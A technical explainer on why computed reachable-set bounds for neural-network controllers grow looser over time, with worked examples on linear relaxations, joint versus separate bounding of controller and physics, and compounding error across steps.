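# Why reachable-set bounds for neural-network controllers loosen over time, and what sampled trajectories show about them

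## What a reachable set is and what an enclosure promises

Reachability analysis is a family of methods from control theory and computer science for working out which states a moving system can reach, given where it starts. Engineers use it to prove that a system is safe by showing that it can't reach any dangerous state, which no amount of test driving can prove. The methods are decades old, but the traditional ones did not handle neural networks, which now steer some drones, cars and legged robots. A neural-network controller is a trained function with many parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do in a state that testing never visited.

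The usual way to prove that a system is safe is to compute, for each future time, a region that contains every state the system could occupy then, and check that the region includes no dangerous states. For neural-network controllers, these regions tend to grow from step to step until they include dangerous states that the real system would never enter. Discussing this growth requires distinguishing between the true set of states the system can reach, the region a program computes, and the points a simulation visits.

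### A network in a loop

The simplest case has linear physics. Let x(t) be the state of the system at step t, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and let u(t) be the control input, such as an acceleration. The system evolves as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The known matrix A describes how the state would develop with no control, and the known matrix B describes how the control input changes the state. The function π is the neural network, which takes in the state and returns a control input. The physics then produces the next state, which becomes the network's next input. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls this a neural feedback loop. Other papers use "neural feedback system" or "neural-network control system" for much the same thing.

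Their main test case is the double integrator, which one can picture as a cart on a frictionless track whose controller sets the acceleration once a second. With position p and velocity v, the equations are

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + 0.5 u(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

If a cart is at rest at position 3 and its network returns −1, one second later it will be at position 2.5, moving at velocity −1. Everett and colleagues trained their network to imitate a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead, using 2,420 pairs of states and control inputs. They compare methods on a tiny network with two hidden layers of five neurons each.

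The function f(x) = A x + B π(x) gives the state after one full turn of the loop, starting from x. Real systems also have disturbances. Everett and colleagues allow for noise in the motion and in the sensor reading, each within known limits but with an unknown distribution. f(x) is then the set of all next states that the allowed disturbances could produce. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also uses a set-valued next-state function, and it allows nonlinear physics.

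### The reachable set

Fix a set X(0) of allowed starting states. The reachable set R(t) contains every state that the system can occupy at step t, and a recursion defines it:

R(0) = X(0), R(t+1) = f(R(t)).

Applying f to a set means applying it to every member and collecting the results. The horizon is the number of steps computed this way. The cart example has a horizon of five one-second steps, and Everett and colleagues show twelve steps, covering 1.2 seconds in total, for a simulated quadrotor. A safety proof holds only up to its horizon. Finding the states a system can reach from a given starting set is the forward problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) contrasts it with the backward problem, which is to find the states from which the system can be driven into a given target set.

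From a single starting state with no disturbance, the recursion can be computed one state at a time, which *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) calls straightforward. A set of starting states has infinitely many members, so a program has to work with a description of the set instead. Linear physics alone would cause little trouble, because a linear map turns a box into a slanted box. The network is harder to handle because it can bend the set. In the common ReLU design, each hidden neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the border between these two cases can run through the set. The network is linear on each side of the border but with different coefficients, so the image of the set is bent where the two sides meet, and other neurons may add more bends.

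A ReLU network has a finite number of bends, and Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, cite the known result that it maps a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra. If the physics is linear, a computer can therefore store the exact reachable set. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) computes it using sets described by a mixture of continuous and on/off variables, but in the worst case the description grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives a much more compact encoding, in which each step adds one on/off variable per ReLU neuron and the description grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

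That is a real gain, but a short description can still be hard to use. Ten neurons over five steps give fifty on/off variables, which allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Each combination may correspond to a separate piece of the reachable set, and a safety proof has to rule out danger in every piece. Solvers can discard many pieces at once, but the worst cases remain hard. Schilling and Zimmermann recount that deciding whether a ReLU network can send any point of one polyhedron into another is NP-complete even for a single pass through the network, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs.

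Their own theorem shows that, with no time horizon, whether the system ever reaches a target is undecidable, so no algorithm settles every case. They prove it by building a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that executes one instruction of a two-counter machine (a minimal model of a computer) at each pass. The physics in their construction only copies the network's output into the next state, so all of the difficulty comes from running the network in a loop. The theorem does not apply to a fixed horizon with linear physics. For nonlinear physics, *POLAR-Express* (2023) points out a separate obstacle, which is that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems.

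### Sound, tight, loose, incorrect

Most methods therefore compute a simpler set that contains R(t), instead of R(t) itself. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes this as the typical approach. The simpler set is called an enclosure, or over-approximation, and is written R̄(t). It is often a box with sides parallel to the axes, because such a box needs only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, which makes four numbers for the cart. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the one-step task as taking a box of current states and finding limits that every next state lies between. They note that even this is nontrivial when a network is involved.

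An enclosure is sound if it contains every reachable state for its step, and incorrect if it misses even one. Much of the literature uses "over-approximation" only for sets that are sound. Here, "enclosure" means the set a program returns, whether or not it is sound, because mistakes in the derivation or bugs in the code can make it miss states. Tightness is a separate property and a matter of degree. A tight enclosure contains little beyond the reachable set, and a loose or conservative one contains a great deal.

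Suppose that at some step the cart can have any position from 1.0 to 1.4 combined with any velocity from −0.6 to −0.4, and no other states are possible. The reachable set at that step is a rectangle on a chart of position against velocity.

A sound and tight enclosure is a slightly larger rectangle that contains the first, for example one from 0.99 to 1.41 in position and from −0.61 to −0.39 in velocity.

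A sound but loose enclosure might run from 0.2 to 2.2 in position and from −1 to 0 in velocity. It contains every state the cart can reach, but it is twenty-five times the size of the small rectangle, and nearly all the states in it are ones the cart cannot be in.

An incorrect enclosure might have the right velocities but only cover positions from 1.0 to 1.3, leaving out the rightmost quarter of the small rectangle. It looks the best of the three on the chart because it is the smallest. Incorrect enclosures can also be enormous. A box from 1.1 to 50 lies almost entirely outside the small rectangle and still misses the cart at 1.05.

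Soundness carries over from one step to the next by induction. If R̄(t) contains R(t), then f(R̄(t)) contains f(R(t)), which is R(t+1), so a method that correctly encloses f(R̄(t)) also encloses R(t+1). The argument doesn't require R̄(t) to be tight. But the new enclosure must also cover the successors of states in R̄(t) that lie outside R(t), which is how excess compounds over the horizon. If one step is incorrect, every later step loses the guarantee, even if some later enclosure happens to contain the reachable set.

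### What a result proves

A typical specification requires the system to avoid certain unsafe states at every step and to end in a goal region. Everett and colleagues count the specification as verified when every enclosure up to the horizon contains none of the unsafe states for its step and the last enclosure lies inside the goal. A sound enclosure contains every state reachable at its step, so if it contains no unsafe states, no reachable state is unsafe at that step.

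An enclosure that overlaps an unsafe region does not prove that the system can reach that region. If there is a wall at position 2.0 on the cart's track, the tight enclosure, which ends at 1.41, proves that the cart does not touch the wall at that step. The loose enclosure extends to 2.2 and overlaps the wall, but only in states that the cart cannot be in. If the wall is at 1.35 instead, the cart can hit it, and the loose enclosure still overlaps it. The overlap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the cart can hit the wall. For this reason, Akinwande and colleagues have their procedure return either "verified" or "inconclusive", and stress that an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe.

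In their experiments, for example, five of the six tools they compared certified the specification on a cruise-control benchmark with a horizon of 50 steps, the fastest in half a second. The sixth, CROWN-Reach, which they had adapted to discrete time, was inconclusive even though the specification held. Their table does not separate results that were too imprecise from program errors, so looseness may not be the whole explanation.

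Even with exact reachable sets, a system that meets its goal requirement can also fail the check for it. Akinwande and colleagues require every trajectory to enter the goal region at some step, which may differ between trajectories. Their check on enclosures requires a single step at which the whole enclosure lies inside the goal. If trajectories enter and leave the goal at different times, there may be no such step.

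Proving that a system is unsafe requires a counterexample, an actual trajectory that enters the unsafe region. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe therefore distinguishes "falsified" from "unknown". The search for counterexamples is a separate field called falsification. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class it among the methods that find bugs effectively but offer weaker guarantees than verification.

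An incorrect enclosure can produce a false proof of safety. If the wall is still at 1.35 and the box ends at 1.3, the box avoids the wall and the program reports "verified", but the cart can still hit the wall. The engineer sees what looks like a valid proof, whereas when a loose enclosure prevents a proof, the engineer can see that there is none.

The scoring rules of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect result lost 150. The exact weights are a convention of the organisers, and the contest covers network verification in general rather than feedback loops. But it would be hard to dispute that a wrong answer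 is worse than no answer from any tool whose output is supposed to be a guarantee. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

### A yardstick made of samples

The reachable set is unknown, so the common way to estimate how loose an enclosure is is by simulation. A sampled trajectory starts from a state drawn at random from X(0) and applies f repeatedly up to the horizon, with a randomly drawn disturbance at each step if the system has any. Each run takes little computation, and many runs together give a set of visited states at every step. The sample box for a step is the smallest axis-aligned box containing those states, so its limits in each coordinate are the lowest and highest values that any run produced at that step.

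Everett and colleagues compare the enclosure with this box. In their measure, which can go by the name of measured looseness,

measured looseness at step t = area of R̄(t) ÷ area of the sample box at step t − 1,

with volume in place of area when the state has more than two coordinates. A value of 0 means that the two areas are equal, and a value of 1 means that the enclosure has twice the area of the sample box.

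For the cart, suppose the simulated states at the step in question span positions from 1.02 to 1.38 and velocities from −0.58 to −0.42. The sample box then has an area of 0.0576, the loose enclosure has an area of 2, and the measured looseness is about 33.7. Using the true reachable set instead of the sample box would give 24. The measured figure is higher because the simulated states did not quite reach the edges of the true set. Everett and colleagues warn that sampled trajectories can miss reachable states.

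## How a single step adds states that cannot occur

Even if the enclosure at one step contains exactly the reachable states, the enclosure that a program computes for the next step will usually include states that the system cannot reach. The program has to bound the network's output, combine that output with the physics, bound the physics too if it is nonlinear, and, if the system moves continuously, cover the time between control updates. Any of these operations can add unreachable states. How the program combines the network with the physics can matter more than how tightly it bounds the network. This can happen even in a system whose state is a single number.

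### A system that halves its state

Let the physics be x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the state one step later. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, and its output is

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and u = −0.5x. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and u = 0.5 · (−x), which is also −0.5x. The network therefore outputs −0.5x for every x, so x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x and each step halves the state. The states reachable from [−r, r] in one step are exactly those in [−0.5r, 0.5r].

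Anyone can check this by hand, but a general-purpose verifier does not use such shortcuts and applies the same procedure to these two neurons as it would to two thousand.

### Straight lines around a bent function

The procedure starts with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound a function from above and below over a given input region. For a ReLU neuron with input z, Li and colleagues use one line if z keeps the same sign over the whole region, because that line describes the neuron exactly. The neuron needs two different lines only when z can have either sign.

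On the range [−r, r], the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, the points (−r, 0) and (r, r). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope λ between 0 and 1:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5r.

The vertical gap between the lines is λr at the left end and (1 − λ)r at the right end. Changing λ moves slack from one end to the other, but the area between the lines stays r².

CROWN, a 2018 algorithm that many later tools build on, carries such lines through a whole network. It works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of those neurons' inputs. These inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes the sums,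 which loses no accuracy, and repeats the procedure until the bound depends only on the network's input.

The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, so the program must bound that range first. Li and colleagues recommend running the same backward procedure on the part of the network before the neuron. For a network of k layers with M neurons each, the total work grows as k²M³.

In the example, the upper bound on u uses the lower line for ReLU(x), whose weight is −0.5, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), whose weight is +0.5. With the same λ for both neurons,

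u ≤ −0.5λx + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5r) = −(0.25 + 0.5λ)x + 0.25r,

and the same steps with the lines exchanged give

u ≥ −(0.25 + 0.5λ)x − 0.25r.

CROWN thus confines the control to a sloping band around the true line u = −0.5x. The band is 0.5r thick vertically for every λ, and λ changes only its slope.

Interval bound propagation is a cruder alternative that computes a range for each neuron, working forward through the layers. Here each hidden neuron has outputs between 0 and r, so u lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r], which happens to be its exact range. In larger networks, according to Li and colleagues, the backward method gives much tighter ranges, because interval propagation treats neurons that depend on the same input as if they were independent. Even when the range is exact, as it is here, it doesn't show which control goes with which state.

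### Why the gap widens with the input region

Doubling r doubles the thickness of the band in the example. A larger region also makes it more likely that a neuron's input can have either sign, and each such neuron needs two lines instead of one. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the CROWN bounds they use for the network are also tighter when the input interval is smaller.

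Networks without kinks behave similarly, but the rate depends on how much information about the function the verifier uses. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) derives three upper bounds on a smooth network's output within a distance ε of a central point. The simplest adds Lε to the output at the centre, where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The second uses the slope at the centre and adds at most ½L₁ε² to allow for changes in the slope, where L₁ limits how fast the slope changes. The third also uses the curvature at the centre, which leaves an allowance of ⅙L₂ε³, where L₂ limits how fast the curvature changes.

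Halving the radius therefore cuts these allowances to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their size. But the constants can be large, and for a wide region the simplest bound may be the tightest of the three. Entesari and Fazlyab compute all three and keep the tightest. Detailed knowledge of the network at one point helps less as the region around that point grows.

### Losing the link between state and control

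The easiest way to analyse the loop is to bound the network first and then hand the range of controls to a tool that handles the physics. In the example, x lies in [−r, r] and u lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r], so the sum x + u lies in

[−r − 0.5r, r + 0.5r] = [−1.5r, 1.5r].

The computed interval grows by half even though the true one shrinks by half, because bounding the state and the control separately allows any state in the range to be paired with any control in the range. To reach 1.5r, the system would have to be at x = r and receive the control u = 0.5r. The network outputs 0.5r only at x = −r. At x = r it outputs −0.5r, which brings the state down to 0.5r.

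The bound on the network, [−0.5r, 0.5r], is already exact, so a better one would not remove the extra states. The kinks do not cause them either. From the starting interval [0.5, 1], neither neuron changes sign, so the network is linear there, yet separate bounding gives a next interval of [0, 0.75], while the true one is [0.25, 0.5].

If the network instead computed u = +0.5x, the range of controls would be the same, and separate bounding would again give [−1.5r, 1.5r]. This time the bound would be exact, because the controller drives the state away from zero. Separate bounding can therefore give the same result for a controller that stabilises the system and one that destabilises it. Feedback control works by choosing a suitable correction for each state, but separate bounding ignores which control goes with which state.

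Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe separate bounding as treating the controller like an adversary. They illustrate this with a continuously moving system that has two state coordinates:

rate of change of x₁ = −2x₁ + x₂
rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The system settles at zero even without control, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box around zero, with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, that the system can never leave. Separate bounding finds no such box for any ξ₁ and ξ₂. At (0, ξ₂), on the upper edge, the real controller pushes down with force 3ξ₂. But the analysis must also allow for the upward push of 3ξ₂ that the controller applies at the opposite point, (0, −ξ₂), and that push would carry the system out of the box.

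An intermediate method bounds the control separately on each edge, so the analysis of the upper edge no longer includes controls from the lower one. It certifies every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.5 and 1.25. Substituting the control law into the physics before computing bounds extends the upper limit to 2.5. The limits differ because x₁ raises the rate of x₂ by x₁ directly and lowers it by 3x₁ through the controller. The edge-by-edge method adds the sizes of these two coefficients to get 4, whereas substitution lets the effects partly cancel, leaving a coefficient of size 2.

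### Bounding network and physics jointly

Substitution works for a neural network too, with the CROWN lines in place of the unknown control law. In the scalar example, putting the upper line for u into the physics gives

x⁺ = x + u ≤ x − (0.25 + 0.5λ)x + 0.25r = (0.75 − 0.5λ)x + 0.25r.

The coefficient of x is positive for every λ between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − 0.5λ)r. The lower line gives −(1 − 0.5λ)r by the same steps. One step therefore multiplies the interval by 1 − 0.5λ. Repeating the calculation ten times from [−1, 1], with each interval feeding the next, gives these results:

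| Calculation | Factor per step | Half-width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Separate bounds | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Joint bounds, λ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint bounds, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Joint bounds, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

After ten steps, the separate calculation gives an interval about 59,000 times as wide as the true one. All five rows describe the same network, and every computed interval is sound.

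The factor depends on the choice of λ. With λ = 0.5, the band around the control has the same slope as the true control law, −0.5, but the factor is 0.75. With λ = 1, the band is too steep, but the factor is exact because the band's lines meet the true function at the points that produce the extreme next states: the upper line at x = r and the lower line at x = −r.

The ranking reverses for bounds on the network alone. The band gives u a range with half-width 0.5r for λ = 0 and r for λ = 1, so an engineer who tuned λ to bound the network as tightly as possible would pick the value that is worst for the loop. In a deeper network, usually no value of λ makes the joint bound exact, but the best lines for the network still need not be the best lines for the system.

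Everett and colleagues turned this substitution into a general method for linear physics, which they call Reach-LP. Applying CROWN over the current enclosure gives them two linear functions of the state that bound each control input. To find the upper limit for one coordinate of the next state, they check the sign of the entry in B that multiplies each control input. If raising the control raises the coordinate, they use the upper line, and otherwise the lower one. Substituting the chosen lines into x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) gives an inequality of the form

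next coordinate ≤ m·x + n,

where the row of numbers m combines the direct effect of the state with its effect through the controller. They then maximise the right-hand side over the current enclosure. For a general polyhedron this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For a box with centre c and half-widths ε, the maximum is simply m·c + |m|·ε + n, where |m| has the same entries as m without their signs. The formula gives the same limits as the linear program about ten times faster.

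Suppose, for illustration, that the network controlling the cart from the previous section computes exactly u = −0.5p − v, and that the current box extends 0.2 to either side of its centre in both position and velocity. Bounded separately, the control extends 0.3 to either side. The next position, p + v + 0.5u, then extends 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.55, and the next velocity, v + u, extends 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the formula for u is substituted first, the next position is 0.75p + 0.5v, which extends 0.25, and the next velocity is −0.5p, which extends 0.1. Bounding the control separately therefore gives a box with eleven times the area.

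Even the smaller box is two and a half times the size of the true set, which is a slanted parallelogram. Passing the whole box to the next step produces the wrapping effect, a main reason the excess compounds over later steps. Joint bounding also has an advantage beyond this made-up controller. In Everett and colleagues' tests on the cart, the two methods that analysed the network and the physics separately had by far the largest errors.

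Modelling an actuator's limits brings back some of the excess. A motor that can deliver at most 1 unit of force delivers 1 even if the network outputs 1.4. Everett and colleagues reproduce this clipping by adding two ReLU layers to the end of the network. These layers match the clipping exactly for any single input, but over a region the verifier has to relax them like any other ReLU. The lower lines for the extra neurons also need a slope of zero, because any other slope would allow controls beyond the limit. A slope of zero gave the loosest joint bound in the scalar example.

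### Interval methods that keep the link

Reach-LP moves from one step to the next, while Jafarpour and colleagues follow the sides of a box in continuous time, using one equation for the lower limits and one for the upper limits. How fast a coordinate's upper limit has to rise depends only on the states on that side of the box. Their 2023 paper compares three ways of bounding the control. The loosest uses every control that the network might output anywhere in the box. A tighter version computes CROWN lines for the whole box but evaluates them only on the side in question. The tightest computes new lines for each side, which takes one CROWN run per state coordinate, while the others need one run in total.

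The 2023 paper proves that the three methods always rank in this order for ReLU networks, but all three still pass a range of controls to the physics. For linear physics, the paper also gives a version that combines the CROWN lines with the matrix A before taking any bounds, and proves that this version is at least as tight as the middle method. With small enough time steps, it produces the same sets as Reach-LP's box formula. Because the two derivations start from different theories, their agreement makes a mistake in either one less likely.

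Nonlinear physics has no fixed matrix to substitute the CROWN lines into. The interaction-based method in Jafarpour and colleagues' *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis* instead bounds the physics' rates of change with respect to the state and the control, then combines those bounds with the lines. This captures the interaction between controller and physics to first order, meaning as far as linear functions can describe it. The separate approach is still practical because it is fast and works with any network verifier and any tool for the physics.

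### Nonlinear physics

A nonlinear system adds excess of its own, even if the bounds on the control are perfect. If the physics contains the product of two quantities x and y that both lie in [−r, r], the standard linear bounds, known as McCormick envelopes, include

−rx − ry − r² ≤ xy ≤ −rx + ry + r².

At x = y = 0 the product xy is zero, but the bounds allow anything from −r² to r². This gap shrinks fourfold when the box is half as wide, whereas the gap for a ReLU on [−r, r] only halves. Li and colleagues bound the sine, which appears in the physics of anything that rotates, using tangents to the curve and straight lines between two of its points.

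Ignoring the dependence between terms within the physics loosens the bounds as much as ignoring the dependence between the physics and the controller. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. Their sum lies in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives the correct range for (x₁ + x₂)², which is [0, 4]. Expanding the square to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and bounding each term separately gives [−2, 4], which includes negative values that a square cannot take. Reaching −2 would require x₁x₂ = −1 in the middle term and x₁ = x₂ = 0 in the squared terms at the same time.

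As in the control loop, the error arises because the state appears twice in x + π(x), and bounding x and π(x) separately lets the state take a different value in each.

No bounding technique is always the tightest. Jafarpour and colleagues compared several on a function with two outputs, with each input in [−0.1, 0.1]. For the output (x₁ + x₂)², plain interval arithmetic gave the exact range, [0, 0.04], and a bound from rates of change at a corner of the box gave [−0.12, 0.16]. For the output x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the corner method gave the exact range, [−0.18, 0.22], and interval arithmetic gave [−0.22, 0.22]. Since both results are sound, a program can compute both and keep only the overlap, though this takes more computation.

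Everett and colleagues extended Reach-LP to systems with polynomial dynamics. They maximise the polynomial and linear terms together, so both are evaluated at the same state. Finding the exact maximum can be NP-hard, so they solve an easier problem, a semidefinite relaxation, whose maximum is never smaller. The bound therefore stays sound, but any gap between the two maxima makes it looser.

### One graph for network and physics

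α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, handles the whole step at once. It represents the function f(x, π(x)), which maps the current state to the next one, as a computation graph whose nodes are elementary operations such as additions, multiplications, sines and ReLUs. The graph contains both the controller's neurons and the terms of the physics, and CROWN's backward procedure runs through all of them.

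In the scalar example, the procedure starts at x⁺ with the sum x + u. The direct path from x contributes a coefficient of 1, and the path through the network contributes −(0.25 + 0.5λ). Both paths lead back to the input, where the procedure adds their coefficients to get 0.75 − 0.5λ, the same coefficient as the substitution gave. The procedure searches the interval for the worst state only once, after this addition, so it cannot use x = r for the physics and x = −r for the network.

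The user does not have to work out the substitution for each new system. The first example in Li and colleagues' tutorial has the form x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a small ReLU network, and is entered as a few lines of ordinary code. But the graph preserves only linear links. The gap between each operation's upper and lower lines, such as the 0.25r in the scalar example, still widens the bounds by its full amount.

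### The time between control updates

A digital controller reads the state at fixed moments and holds its output constant until the next reading, which is called a zero-order hold. The physical system keeps moving between readings. A drone that is clear of a thin wall at two consecutive readings may have flown through it between them, so a safety proof has to cover the whole interval.

To make the scalar example a system of this kind, let the rate of change of the state equal u, and let the controller update once per second. After τ seconds the state is x + τu = (1 − 0.5τ)x, which reaches 0.5x just as the next update is due. A set that covers the entire second must contain all of [−r, r] because the system starts there, so including those states adds no excess. Excess arises if the program starts the next second from this set, because the bound is then multiplied by 1 at each step instead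 of 0.5. A program avoids this by computing a separate set for the moment of the next update.

Usually the rate of change depends on the moving state, and no simple formula gives the path. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, use Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. They find the interval by guessing one and testing it. For example, a state might start at some x₀ between −1 and 1 and decay at a rate equal to its own value over a time step of 0.1 seconds. A first-order polynomial for the state after τ seconds is x₀(1 − τ).

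Suppose the program guesses that the error never exceeds 0.01. Putting the polynomial and this error into the equation of motion and integrating gives a new error of at most 0.5 · 0.1² + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.006. This is less than 0.01, which confirms the guess, and repeating the calculation lowers the bound to about 0.0056. If the new error had been larger than the guess, the program would have tried a larger guess. The true error is at most about 0.0048, so the excess is below 0.001, but the program adds some excess at every time step, and there may be many time steps between two control updates.

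The link between state and control can also be lost here. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, alternates between bounding the controller at each update and following the physics until the next one. It represents the control as a linear function of the same variables that describe the state, plus an error interval. The band in the scalar example has this form, with −(0.25 + 0.5λ)x as the linear part and ±0.25r as the error. DiffReach then treats the control as an extra state coordinate whose rate of change is zero, which preserves the link until the next update.

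According to Shen and Chou, closely related earlier tools typically turn the state's Taylor model into a box before bounding the network. If high positions occur only with low velocities, the box also includes high positions with high velocities, so the bound on the network has to cover states that never occur.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, a tool that passes only intervals from one step to the next, for a quadrotor over ten steps from 128 random starting sets. Immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and numerical overflow made their volume infinite in up to 95% of cases. Shen and Chou developed one of the two tools, and because their comparison covers ten steps, it cannot separate the excess that each step adds from the growth of existing excess.

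## Why the excess grows with the number of steps

Each step adds excess and carries forward the excess from earlier steps. The total may level off after a few dozen steps or grow a thousandfold. Much of this difference follows from a short inequality.

### Old excess and new excess

Excess is easier to follow through many steps as a distance than as an area. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. A sound enclosure contains the whole reachable set, so the Hausdorff distance between them is the largest distance from a point in the enclosure to the nearest reachable state. Let e(t) be this distance at step t. In the first section's example, where the cart's true set was a small rectangle, the loose enclosure has e = 0.89, the distance from its corner at position 2.2 and velocity 0 to the rectangle's corner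 at position 1.4 and velocity −0.4. The tight enclosure has e = 0.014.

The Lipschitz constant L of the closed loop is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the same disturbance acts on both. Let δ(t) be the excess that the step itself adds, measured as the Hausdorff distance between the computed enclosure R̄(t+1) and f(R̄(t)), the set of true successors of all states in the current enclosure. Every source of excess described in the previous section contributes to δ(t).

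Now take any point z in the new enclosure R̄(t+1). Some true successor f(x) lies within δ(t) of z, where x is a state in the old enclosure. The state x may be unreachable, but some reachable state y lies within e(t) of it, so f(y) lies within L·e(t) of f(x). The route from z to f(x) and on to f(y) is therefore no longer than L·e(t) + δ(t). By the triangle inequality, the direct route from z to f(y) is no longer than that either. Since f(y) is reachable at step t+1 and z could be any point of the enclosure,

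e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + δ(t).

The first enclosure is the starting set itself, so e(0) = 0. Applying the inequality T times gives

e(T) ≤ δ(T−1) + L·δ(T−2) + L²·δ(T−3) + … + L^(T−1)·δ(0).

If every step adds the same δ, the sum is δ·(1 − L^T)/(1 − L), or T·δ when L is exactly 1. With δ = 0.01, it comes to the following:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
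| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the three loops still look similar, so a short test is a poor guide to behavior over a long horizon. With L = 0.9, the last ten of the fifty steps supply about 65% of the total excess, because earlier contributions have mostly decayed. With L = 1.1, the first ten steps supply 62%, and the 0.01 from the first step has grown to 1.07. If a loop stretches distances, a program that can compute tight bounds for only a few steps should therefore choose early ones.

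With linear physics and a ReLU network, the loop is piecewise linear. If the enclosure is convex, such as a box, L is the largest stretching factor among the linear pieces it touches. As the enclosure grows, it can touch more pieces, so L can rise.

The inequality gives only an upper bound, because it assumes that old excess always points in the direction that the loop stretches most, and often it doesn't. Still, exponential growth is common well beyond neural networks. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap (2026) name it as a chief reason why differential equations are hard to solve with guaranteed error bounds, since approximation errors typically grow this way over time and a long enough simulation breaks down.

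### A larger enclosure makes the next step looser

The table assumes that δ stays at 0.01, but in practice δ also grows, because the bounds on the network and the physics loosen as the enclosure widens. Everett and colleagues describe this as a difficulty with large starting sets. Excess from earlier steps has the same effect, because it also enlarges the region that the next relaxation must cover.

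Suppose each step adds 0.01 plus a fixed fraction b of the excess already present. Such a proportional rule roughly suits ReLU neurons, whose upper and lower lines move apart in proportion to the range of the input. The inequality becomes

e(t+1) ≤ (L + b)·e(t) + 0.01,

so the feedback acts exactly like an increase in L. Take a loop with L = 0.9, which without feedback would have an excess of at most 0.10 after fifty steps. With b = 0.05 the limit rises to 0.18, and with b = 0.1 it rises to 0.5. With b = 0.2 it reaches 11.6, the same as for a loop that stretches distances by a tenth at every step. In the previous section's system that halves its state, L is only 0.5, but separate bounding adds an excess equal to the current half-width, which is why the interval grew by half at each step.

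Nonlinear physics can make the growth more abrupt. The bounds on a product of two quantities loosen with the square of the range, so suppose each step adds 0.01 + 0.5·e(t)² in a loop that again has L = 0.9. If the excess is as large as the inequality allows, it is 0.12 at step 20, 0.35 at step 40, 6.9 at step 50 and about 470 at step 52. The enclosure is only moderately loose over the first forty steps, which gives little warning of the later growth.

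If the coefficient of the squared term is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the excess levels off near 0.14 and stays there. A level at which the excess can settle exists only if

(1 − L)² ≥ 4 × (fixed part of δ) × (coefficient of the squared term),

which puts the threshold in this example at a coefficient of 0.25. Small changes in the bounds near such a threshold can therefore decide whether an analysis succeeds. A somewhat larger starting set can also push a calculation over it, because it raises the fixed part of δ.

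Similar feedback probably occurs in real tools. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, tested ways of simplifying enclosures on eleven nonlinear scenarios taken from a verification competition and earlier literature. With some of the established methods, some runs did not finish because the sets exploded. Shen and Chou recorded infinite volumes for the tool immrax within ten steps, which looks like the same kind of failure. Neither experiment isolates the cause, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the feedback and how much from the loop's own stretching.

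### The wrapping effect

A program can compute the successors of a set exactly and still add excess when it stores the result. If it stores only boxes, it must wrap a box around the successors, and the next step starts from the whole box, including the excess. The resulting growth is called the wrapping effect.

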